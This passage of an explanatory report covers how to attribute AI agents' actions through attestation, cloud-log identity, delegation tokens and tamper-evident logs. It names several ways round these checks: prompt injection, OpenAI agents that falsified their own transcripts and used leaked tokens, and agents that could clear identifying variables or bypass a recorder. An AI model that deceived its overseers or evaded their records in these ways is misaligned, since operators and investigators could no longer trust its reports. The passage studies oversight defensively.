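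None of this shows what the agent was told after it started. Suppose agent A reads a web page with a hidden instruction to delete table T. Otsuka and colleagues write that in this kind of hijacking, known as prompt injection, the token remains valid, the model's hash still matches and "every cryptographic check passes". The harness could hash each incoming message and extend a register with the hash. This would preserve evidence of what the agent read and in what order, but not of which message led to the deletion. Running the model again may not identify that message either, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

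Some companies already use parts of this approach. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, has deployed a system that checks properties of a program, such as the hash of its container image, before giving it a short-lived credential. They also describe CrossGuard, a design that lets AI systems in Intel and AMD TEEs verify each other. They give no running costs for either, and say basic measurements of verification overhead across large fleets of agents are still needed.

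The overhead of measuring the weights depends largely on how often the operator loads them. A server that hashes 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds to measure 140 gigabytes of weights. That delay is trivial for a model that runs for a month, but not for one that the operator reloads for every five-minute task. Agent instances that share a loaded model can also share its measurement.

### The Nikon camera

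Proving which camera took a photograph is a simpler version of the same problem. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with a service to increase "the credibility of images". The camera attached a signed record of origin to each photograph, in a format from an industry group called C2PA. Anyone could check the record, which was supposed to show that this camera had taken the picture.

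Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera could combine several exposures into one image, including an exposure from a camera without the signing service. In Horshack's test, the signing camera contributed only a black frame, and the result still passed a public verification tool. He later made the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The camera had signed an image without checking where it came from, so Horshack did not have to steal the key or break the cryptography.

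Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. About two weeks later it told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Honest photographers lost their proof of origin too. A timestamp token could not have preserved that proof for a genuine photograph taken on 1 September, because the flaw had existed since the firmware's release and there was no earlier safe period.

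Revocation also worked badly. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools could look for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. When Horshack switched the check on, the false images failed, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* reported that the service was still disabled in August 2026.

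Newer designs are meant to verify more of what reaches the signing key. Apple's system for the iPhone 18 Pro signs pixel data at the sensor, but InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports the objection that someone can still photograph a screen. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. A harness has no similar test for a file that another agent sends it.

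### TEE.fail

The Nikon camera misused its key but did not leak it. A month later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that attestation keys could be extracted from widely used server processors with a device that observes the traffic between the processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data can produce the same encrypted text each time, which leaves patterns. Intel's older TEEs had stronger memory encryption. Weakening it let Intel protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

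The researchers attacked a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and extracted a key used to authenticate its processor's attestation reports. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, much like the forwarding trick that can defeat a TPM check. One of the applications they attacked, a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

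Researchers extracted signing keys from cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. An attacker could steal a harness's log-signing key the same way if the harness keeps it in such a machine.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. The attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. Two attacks on older memory that had appeared a few weeks earlier cost about $1,000 and less than $50 (The Hacker News, 2025).

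Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in its current processors. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and expected software countermeasures to be expensive.

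The manufacturers' position makes sense for a guarded data centre. But six months after TEE.fail, Otsuka and colleagues still described TEEs as protecting code from "even the hardware owner", which is no longer true of these processors.

### Who can reach the server

An attestation report is therefore only as reliable as the physical security of the server, which the report often doesn't mention. The Ritual engineer compares what the three largest cloud companies vouch for:

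| Service | Does the provider sign a statement that the machine is its own? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Intel and AMD virtual machines | No | Anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own server and get a similar report |
| Microsoft's Intel and AMD virtual machines | Yes | The processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which outsiders can't match to the published source code |
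| Amazon's Nitro | Yes | It doesn't use a processor-based TEE, so the customer has to trust Amazon |

Google was reportedly working on a way to link its machines to its data centres. It also offers a more restricted service that does provide a signed statement.

Intel has published a method called Platform Ownership Endorsement that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. If someone resets the processor to its factory state, its identity changes and the old endorsement no longer applies. A report forged under the old identity would then fail. The method is optional, and Intel had not released the tools for it when the engineer wrote. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are introducing checks on a server's location, or lists of specific processors they know are in secure places.

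These measures help a verifier who trusts the hosting company. If an AI company rents its servers, its staff normally can't reach the memory, so a report with the cloud provider's endorsement is good evidence of what the company loaded. If the company under investigation owns the data centre, its staff can reach the hardware, and it can easily afford the $1,000. To rely on the report, a regulator would then need its own inspections, seals on the machines or another party's records.

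### Attestation as evidence of who acted

Even so, forging an attestation report on a well-guarded server is much harder than using a leaked password. If Hugging Face had accepted users' tokens only from machines that could attest to an approved key, the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found would have been useless on their own. This requirement would be a heavy burden on ordinary users, many of whom switch between computers. It also wouldn't have exposed the code that the agents ran on Hugging Face's own servers, because a report on how a server started can remain accurate while an intruder is using the server.

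With hardware attestation, signed hashes of the model weights would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI's agents of May and July ran on identical weights, without revealing the weights. The hashes would not have shown whether one model was a later version of the other, because any further training changes the hash completely.

The falsified transcripts are a harder case. The agents altered them during the test, so the measurements from start-up could have been correct throughout.

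## Telling an engineer from the engineer's agent in a cloud log

Attestation can show that a laptop loaded an unmodified harness, but not whether the harness or the person at the keyboard sent a particular command. Suppose an engineer logs in to AWS, Amazon's cloud, and asks agent A to delete old test data. The agent runs the same command-line program that the engineer uses, and the program uses the engineer's saved credentials. If table T later turns out to be missing, the cloud's log shows the engineer's user name, the laptop's network address and the name of the program, whether the agent or the engineer ran the command.

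According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate parties with their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, much as OpenAI did with Artifactory, and the rest let agents inherit people's credentials.

A log can also leave out the user instead of the agent. Teleport, a company that sells access-control software, describes agents that run in the cloud under their own account. When a user asks such an agent to list stored files, the log records "agentcore-bot" but not the user. An investigator needs both names in the entry to know who gave the instruction and what carried it out.

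### Labels that the caller chooses

AWS records requests in a log called CloudTrail. Engineers often work by taking on a role, a set of permissions they use for one session, and the session's name appears in the log. Security Boulevard's *Solving the AWS Roles Mystery* (2021) gives a murder-mystery example in which the log names "butler/wearing_a_mask". Here "butler" is the role and "wearing_a_mask" is the session name, the only clue to who was using the role.

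The program that starts a session normally chooses its name. A harness could name its sessions "aidan-agent", which would help an investigator as long as the harness always used the right name and the agent only started sessions through it. But an agent that started its own session could name it "aidan", and an engineer who wanted to blame the agent could name a session "aidan-agent". These false names would look as convincing in the log as the accurate one.

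AWS (2021) added a "source identity" to the log. This identity stays the same when a user switches roles, so an investigator no longer has to piece together several entries to find the user. It doesn't distinguish the engineer from the agent, because an agent that uses the engineer's session has the same source identity.

A label is better evidence if it comes in a token from an identity provider, the server that checks people's logins. In an example from AWS, the provider adds an employee's department to the token, and AWS attaches it to the session. The employee can't change the department without invalidating the provider's signature. But if a provider just copies a label from a harness, the signed label is no more reliable than the harness.

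### Steele's demonstration

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how a provider can get better evidence. The demonstration, published on 1 December, is a small program for Mac laptops that fetches AWS credentials in three steps:

1. **Detect the agent.** When a harness starts another program, it usually passes on environment variables, which are named settings that the new program can read. Amp, Claude Code and Codex, three harnesses for writing software, each set one that contains the current session's identifier. Steele's program looks for these variables.
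2. **Have an identity provider vouch for the result.** The program reports what it found to the provider. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest lets the provider check that the report came from an unaltered copy of the program, so an agent can't substitute a version that always reports a human. The provider then signs a token with the details.
3. **Carry the details into the log.** AWS checks the signature and copies the details into CloudTrail. This uses an enhanced version of a feature called trusted identity propagation, which AWS had only recently launched. An earlier version, which AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes, put the user's identifier in the log.

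An agent might try to avoid this by reading credentials the engineer saved on the laptop earlier. Steele's program encrypts saved credentials with a key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its processor. It also ties each credential to the result of the first step, so a credential saved for the engineer won't decrypt when the program detects an agent.

Steele shows the log entry for a harmless request, GetCallerIdentity, which asks AWS whose credentials the caller is using. The "before" column here is a reconstruction, without the details that the program added:

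| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 1 December 2026, 11:22:45 | The same |
| Request | GetCallerIdentity | The same |
| Session name | aidan | aidan@amp |
| On behalf of | Absent | aidan |
| Agent | Absent | amp |
| Agent session | Absent | T-01a23088-452b-732d-aa36-8e4103be2f0d |
| Device serial number | Absent | J67WRH06T2 |
| Evidence of an agent | Absent | env |

The new session name would be weak evidence by itself, since another program could have chosen it. The fields below it are stronger because they come from the identity provider. The last field, "env", records that the program detected the agent from environment variables, so a reader can judge how far to trust the result.

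The tool deserves only moderate trust. A malicious agent could start the program without the telltale variables and disguise which process started it. Steele acknowledges this, calls the detection "best-effort" and intends the tool more for improving operations than for security. An AI wrote all the code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely.

An entry that names an agent is therefore better evidence than one that doesn't. An entry without the agent fields doesn't prove that a person acted. Most agents have no reason to hide, but the OpenAI agents that falsified their transcripts might well have cleared a variable too. An engineer could also set the variable by hand before deleting table T. If the harness kept a transcript of that session, an investigator could check the transcript for the command.

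Steele points out that a company could also use the fields to let engineers open certain files while refusing their agents. This is riskier than using the fields in an investigation, because an agent that is refused has a reason to clear the variables and try again. For sensitive roles, Steele suggests adding Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check. A fingerprint would show that a person had approved the use of the role, but not each later command.

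### What "the agent" means in the entry

The word "amp" in Steele's entry is the name of a harness. Someone who asks which agent deleted a table might want to know any of six things, and the entry answers some of them much better than others:

| Possible meaning | What Steele's entry records |
|---|---|
| Model version | Nothing |
| Harness | "amp", without a version number |
| Instance | Nothing directly, though the session and device narrow it down |
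| Session | A unique identifier |
| User | "aidan" |
| Organisation | An AWS account number and the identity provider's address |

A session and an instance are easy to confuse. If an engineer closes a session in the evening and resumes it the next morning, the session identifier may stay the same even though the harness has started a new run. Of the entries listed, the session identifier is probably the most useful for finding out who deleted table T, because it leads to the transcript. If a fault in the model caused the deletion, other companies would want to know the model version, which the log doesn't contain.

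Login standards have a similar ambiguity. OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account, assigns each program an identifier, but people have not always been clear about whether it stands for the software or for one running copy. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this ambiguity at the IETF's November meeting.

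### Identities for running programs

Steele's method starts with a person's login and adds the agent. Another approach gives the agent its own identity. Engineers already do this for workloads, which are running programs or containers. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used framework for this. When a workload requests an identity, the SPIFFE software checks properties of the requesting process, then issues a short-lived certificate or token, so the workload doesn't need a stored password.

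Otsuka and colleagues note that this can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of the same agent. Like attestation, though, it can't show whether the agent inside is following an attacker's instructions. If a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task) is a second conversation inside the same process, a check on the process can't distinguish it from its parent.

A workload's token should also be hard to use if stolen. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it, as happened with the 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens. A key-bound token contains the hash of a public key, and the server accepts it only from a caller who signs the request with the matching private key. The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, has been writing a standard for such credentials. According to the IETF's notes, its drafters hoped in July 2026 to finish before the November meeting.

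Key binding would not solve the laptop problem, because Agent A doesn't need to copy the engineer's key if it can run a program that uses the key.

### From user to agent to sub-agent to tool

The IETF's standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, lets one token name both a user and the party acting for that user. Suppose Alice asks agent A to tidy a database. Agent A sends Alice's token and its own to an authorisation server. The server checks both and returns a new token with Alice as its subject and agent A in the "act" (actor) field.

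Agent A then gives part of the job to sub-agent B, which uses a separate tool to reach the database. If each party makes an exchange before it acts, the tokens change like this:

| Who uses the token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Alice | Agent A | None |
| Sub-agent B | Alice | Sub-agent B | Agent A |
| Database tool | Alice | Database tool | Sub-agent B, agent A |

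If the database logs the whole token from the last row, an investigator can trace the deletion of table T back to Alice. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors in the token are only informational, so the database must ignore them when it decides whether to allow the request.

The user's identity is often lost at the tool, because many tools log in to the database with their own account and the database records only that account. This is how "agentcore-bot" ends up in the log without a user. The tool may have a record of who sent the request, but an investigator has to find the tool's log and match it to the database's.

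The link can also break earlier. RFC 8693 allows an exchange in which agent A sends only Alice's token and gets back one with no actor, so everything the agent does looks like Alice's work. Agent A could also hand its own token to sub-agent B, which would make the two agents indistinguishable. Some services don't use OAuth at all. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked on an IETF mailing list in May how a chain should continue when one step relies on a browser cookie or a simple API key.

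Delegation chains between companies are harder still. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, holds that each step should be able to narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The company at the end of the chain often can't verify this from the token, so it has to trust the policy of the issuer, with which it may have no agreement.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

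Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a way for organisations to check each other's agents without a central authority. Each organisation runs a certificate authority for its own agents and gives its public key to its partners. Software outside the AI model then does five things when a request arrives:

1. It checks that the agent signed the request with its own private key. The agent's identifier is the hash of the matching public key.
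2. It checks that the certificate comes from a partner's authority, hasn't expired and names an agent from that partner's organisation.
3. It compares the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions.
4. It applies rules to each tool call, such as a ban on changing another organisation's data.
5. It adds a signed entry to a hash chain, with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool.

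Nguyen and Husain tested the first four steps in a simulation of university offices. They tried 14 kinds of attack on agents running on five AI models, usually with 75 trials of each. A selection of the results:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
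| An agent uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% |

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, a negligible delay when a model often needs seconds to respond. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

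Without ATI, an attack failed only if the model refused, so the first column depends heavily on the choice of models. Nguyen and Husain used old, small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models might refuse more often. Some trials without ATI may also have been scored on empty replies. The perfect scores are more reliable because they come from fixed checks in code. But for three of the attacks, the researchers ran only some of the configurations and inferred the rest. Across the 11 attacks run in every configuration, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

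These figures measure blocked attacks, not whether an investigator could tell who had acted. The researchers tested the log only briefly. It detected every alteration they tried but missed deletions from the end. It also doesn't yet record who delegated a task to whom. In table T's example, it could show which agent made the request and which model carried it out, but not how the task passed from Alice to sub-agent B.

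The design also depends on the integrity of the machine running the agent, since a compromised machine could report the approved model while running another. On an engineer's laptop, an agent that can still reach the engineer's credentials can bypass the design more simply by using them instead of its own certificate.

### NIST and the IETF

No standard yet covers the whole chain. In February 2026, NIST published Booth, Fisher and colleagues' concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards, such as SPIFFE and OAuth, to agents. NIST asked for comments on questions including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's approval.

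The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. By then NIST was planning the project, which would demonstrate how organisations could identify and authorise agents. The concept paper limits the first stage to agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. That scope suits the laptop problem but leaves out agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

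The IETF's work on delegation is at an earlier stage. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to discuss a new working group. It argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens, but can't connect a user's intent to the resulting actions across several organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but held a session on the subject at its 14–20 November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour for the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions.

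*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft from September, explains what the group might build. It gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Each party would keep its own records and pass a shared identifier along with each request, so that someone could find out which agent was at fault. Someone other than the agent's operator would normally store the records, because an agent's own account isn't enough to convince an outsider.

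Several other proposals overlap with this one. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body, is now discussing the other. The WIMSE group is also working on AIMS, an identity management system for agents. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS as a combination of existing standards with unfinished security sections. If companies adopt different schemes, a chain between them could break where the schemes meet.

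### The privacy objection

An identifier for an agent can also identify the person who uses it. Flanagan worries that services could use such identifiers to connect a person's activities on different sites, as advertisers already do with web browsing. Agents could reveal more than browsing does, because their instructions include reasons and limits. For example, a visit to an airline's website reveals much less than an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out.

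The IETF proposal makes this concern more pressing because it would deliberately connect users' prompts and approvals to what their agents do. Kühlewind and Birkholz partly answer the concern by arguing that users need records to protect their own privacy. If an assistant sends someone's home address to a delivery company, for example, an audit trail can show who received it. This is a good reason to give users access to such records, but it doesn't justify showing them to every service in the chain.

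Flanagan answers by asking what each party needs to know. A service can check that an agent has permission to book a room without identifying who gave it. A website that only presents information in a form agents can use may not need to identify the agent. Liability is the strongest reason for identification, because after a harmful action someone has to establish which parties were involved and what authority they had.

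A log can reveal private information even when its contents are hidden. ATI stores only a hash of what an agent sends to a tool, but someone who suspects that the agent looked up a particular student can hash the likely request and compare the two hashes. Nguyen and Husain also accept that certificates and logs may reveal which organisations work together, and that records about students would need further protection.

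The objection is weaker for Steele's log, because the engineer is using the employer's cloud account and the employer already records the user name. It would matter more if the same token went to outside services, which could recognise the laptop by its serial number. The employer could instead give each service a random identifier for each session and keep the list that connects identifiers to engineers. A service that found a problem could then ask the employer to identify the engineer, but the service would depend on the employer's list and willingness to answer, which works poorly if the employer is under suspicion.

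## Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

An organisation that operates AI agents usually keeps their logs too, so after an incident it could quietly change an entry. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent such a change, but it lets other people detect it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a working prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. It intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and writes an entry with eight fields. For the deletion of table T, they might contain:

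| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model's request to delete table T |
| Policy check | The rule that examined the request, its version and its verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved the request, when, and what prompt they saw |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the database |
| Effects | The database's reply |
| Context | Hashes of the documents the agent had used, and whether this was a test or a live system |
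| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | The agent that asked for the deletion, and the hash of its own log entry |

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a drawback, because the agents' reasoning helped investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion recognise false outputs in the transcripts.

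Each entry also has a timestamp, a sequence number and the recorder's identity. If two tool calls run at once, the recorder numbers them in the order it logs them, which may not be the order in which they took effect.

### A hash chain by hand

The recorder links its entries in a hash chain. This example uses the toy hash from the Certificate Transparency example and represents each entry's content as a number from 0 to 99.

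| Entry | Content | Content number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:10, agent A reads its task | 23 | 0 | 3 × 0 + 7 × 23 = 161 | 61 |
| 2 | 14:03:07, agent A deletes table T | 58 | 61 | 3 × 61 + 7 × 58 = 589 | 89 |
| 3 | 14:03:20, agent A reports to Alice | 41 | 89 | 3 × 89 + 7 × 41 = 554 | 54 |
| 4 | 14:05:00, agent A finishes | 76 | 54 | 3 × 54 + 7 × 76 = 694 | 94 |

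Suppose someone changes "table T" to "table S" in entry 2, so that its content number becomes 59. A verifier who recalculates the hash gets 96, the last two digits of 3 × 61 + 7 × 59 = 596. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 89, so the verifier can detect the change.

But whoever made the change can also update the later entries to match. If they put 96 into entry 3, its hash becomes 75. If they then put 75 into entry 4, its hash becomes 57, and the chain is consistent again. Only someone who knows that the log used to end in 94 can detect the change.

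An operator can rewrite the dates in the same way. If nobody else has seen a hash, the operator can rebuild the whole log with every entry dated a week earlier, and it will pass every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. A Merkle tree, the structure that certificate logs use, has the same weakness. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses one to record agents' actions on personal computers, and concedes that someone with full control of the computer can change the entries and rebuild the tree. Signatures don't help if the operator holds the signing key, and neither do forward-secure keys if the operator kept the starting key.

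### How far an operator can backdate an entry

The remedy is anchoring, which means regularly placing a recent hash where the operator can't change it. The Flight Recorder does this in batches, typically of 100 events. It combines the events' hashes in a Merkle tree and then calculates

R(t) = hash(M(t) followed by R(t − 1)),

where M(t) is the tree's root for batch t and R(t − 1) is the value for the batch before. It publishes R(t), which is only 32 bytes long, on a blockchain, a public list of transactions that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. If the operator later removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

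Suppose the operator anchors the log every ten minutes, including at 14:00 and 14:10. An engineer withdraws agent A's permission at 14:03:12, but the database doesn't apply the change, and the agent deletes table T at 14:08:20. Until 14:10, the operator can rebuild all the entries since 14:00 and date the deletion 14:03:07, which makes it look authorised, and the anchors won't reveal the change. The operator can't plausibly date the deletion 13:58, because it would then belong in the batch anchored at 14:00.

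With an anchor every ten minutes, the operator can backdate an entry only as far as the previous anchor, which is always less than ten minutes earlier. If the blockchain takes another 30 seconds to publish the value, the operator can substitute a different value in that time, and the limit rises to ten and a half minutes. With an anchor every minute, the operator could date the deletion no earlier than 14:08:00, well after the engineer withdrew the permission.

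These limits hold only if the verifier rejects entries dated before the previous anchor and notices late anchors. An operator who skipped the 14:10 anchor and blamed a network fault would have until 14:20 to rewrite the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having someone outside the company watch for irregular anchors.

Anchoring doesn't stop an operator from dating an event later than it happened. An operator could delete something at 13:50, wait until 14:05 to record the deletion, and log it as if it had just happened. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an anchor, like a timestamp token, proves only that a record existed by a certain time.

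An operator could also anchor two versions of the log and later produce the more convenient one. To prevent this, each recorder must announce its blockchain identity in advance. If two values are published under that identity for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

### Showing an auditor only three events

An agent's log may contain personal data or trade secrets, so the Flight Recorder can encrypt the full content of each event and store it separately. The chain contains only hashes and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each event from its batch's key.

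If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over only the keys for those three events. The auditor decrypts each event, checks that its hash matches the log entry, and checks that the entry belongs to an anchored batch. The three keys don't help the auditor decrypt anything else. But if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the court can decrypt every event in that batch. Someone has to preserve the encrypted content, because an anchor can't restore it.

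### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on simulated agents with up to 10,000 events. To test its security, they made each of four kinds of change at ten positions in a 10,000-event log:

| Change | Detected by the hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
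| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace the rest of the log with a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain didn't detect edits and deletions of the last event because no later entry contained its hash. Only the fourth change resembles what a determined operator would do, since it leaves a consistent chain. The 100% detection rate for that change applies to a log that was already anchored. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so the test didn't cover the period before an anchor, when an operator can still rewrite entries undetected.

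Recording an event took about 48 microseconds at the median and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible for most tool calls. A replay of five real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, but those sessions contained only 38 events in total.

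The separate fields made some searches much easier. In one simulated incident, a keyword search for safety checks in the plain log returned 79 results, but only one was relevant. Searching the policy field returned only that one. The researchers planted the incident and chose the queries themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

The cost of anchoring depends mostly on the blockchain. The researchers measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network, then estimated fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it. For 100,000 events at one per second, they estimated:

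| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At the same prices, anchoring every ten minutes would cost about $990 a day on Ethereum and 33 cents on the cheaper network. Actual fees vary considerably.

### Blockchains and the alternatives

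The operator could instead send the hash to a timestamping authority or a transparency log. Each option asks the verifier to trust something different:

| Anchor | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority's honesty, clock and private key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or outsiders who check that everyone sees the same log |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and nobody can rewrite its settled history |

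The main argument for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on an intermediary beforehand. No single authority can issue a false timestamp as a favor, and the anchors survive if the operator goes out of business. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that, of the configurations they evaluated, only anchoring on a blockchain let a neutral third party verify the log. But they didn't build a version with a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so they compared blockchain anchoring only with having no outside anchor.

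They accept that either alternative may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. Many disputes between companies arise under a contract, which could name a timestamping authority. A blockchain also requires some agreement, because the verifier must know which blockchain identity belongs to the recorder.

A blockchain also gives a less precise time than a timestamping authority can, and Brömme points out that the order of its transactions may depend on fees and network delays. The order of two companies' anchors therefore doesn't show whose agent acted first. The cheaper networks often rely on one company to order transactions. That company could delay an anchor, although users can usually bypass it by submitting the anchor through Ethereum directly.

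A blockchain seems most useful for agents that deal with strangers. For agents inside one company or under an existing contract, tokens from two authorities are probably enough. An operator that wants more protection can also send the same hash to a blockchain.

### Who can check what the harness wrote

Anchors protect an entry only after the harness has written it, so they can't show that the entry was true when written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Aider, for a record that an outsider could check against something the harness didn't write. None had one. Three kept an audit log that readers had to take on trust, and the other 13 kept nothing suitable.

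An AI model made these judgments by reading the frameworks' code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified. People rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to Aider and made it write false records in 28 runs. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after Aider wrote them.

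Another harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls that the model had made, with no sign of a gap.

Careful reading was not a reliable check. The researchers made one small change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers whether someone had altered them:

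| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

In 91% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the software fault the agent was working on, so these readers weren't simply confused by the records. A stronger model might notice more alterations, but a well-made omission leaves little evidence for any model to find.

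A second record, kept by software that the harness couldn't control, worked much better. It included all messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. The researchers compared it with the harness's own record. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an alteration.

In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs took place. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the only flags it raised on 84 unaltered records were for SWE-agent's real omissions. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. False alarms fell to one after the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences, but they wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records.

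The comparison still accepted false entries from an AI model that had access to the rules. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed.

When the harness falsified both its own record and what it sent to the model, the ledger's copy of their messages contained the same false information. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result. The ledger's separate list of programs exposed the change every time because it showed that the test had ended with an error.

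Because the operator kept the ledger, Dai and colleagues also compared it with the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched. This comparison is a good check on an operator that rents its model from another company. It would have been less useful in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider. The study was small, with five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each.

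### Events that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that the Flight Recorder has no trace of an action that bypasses it. Such an action leaves no gap in the sequence numbers, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. Running the recorder in attested hardware would make it harder to bypass, but an operator with physical access to the server might defeat the attestation.

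The usual remedy is a record at a point that every action of a certain kind has to pass, such as a mail gateway or a database. Suppose the database that holds table T logs 200 commands from agent A, and the agent's own log contains 194 of them. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure:

coverage = matched events ÷ expected events.

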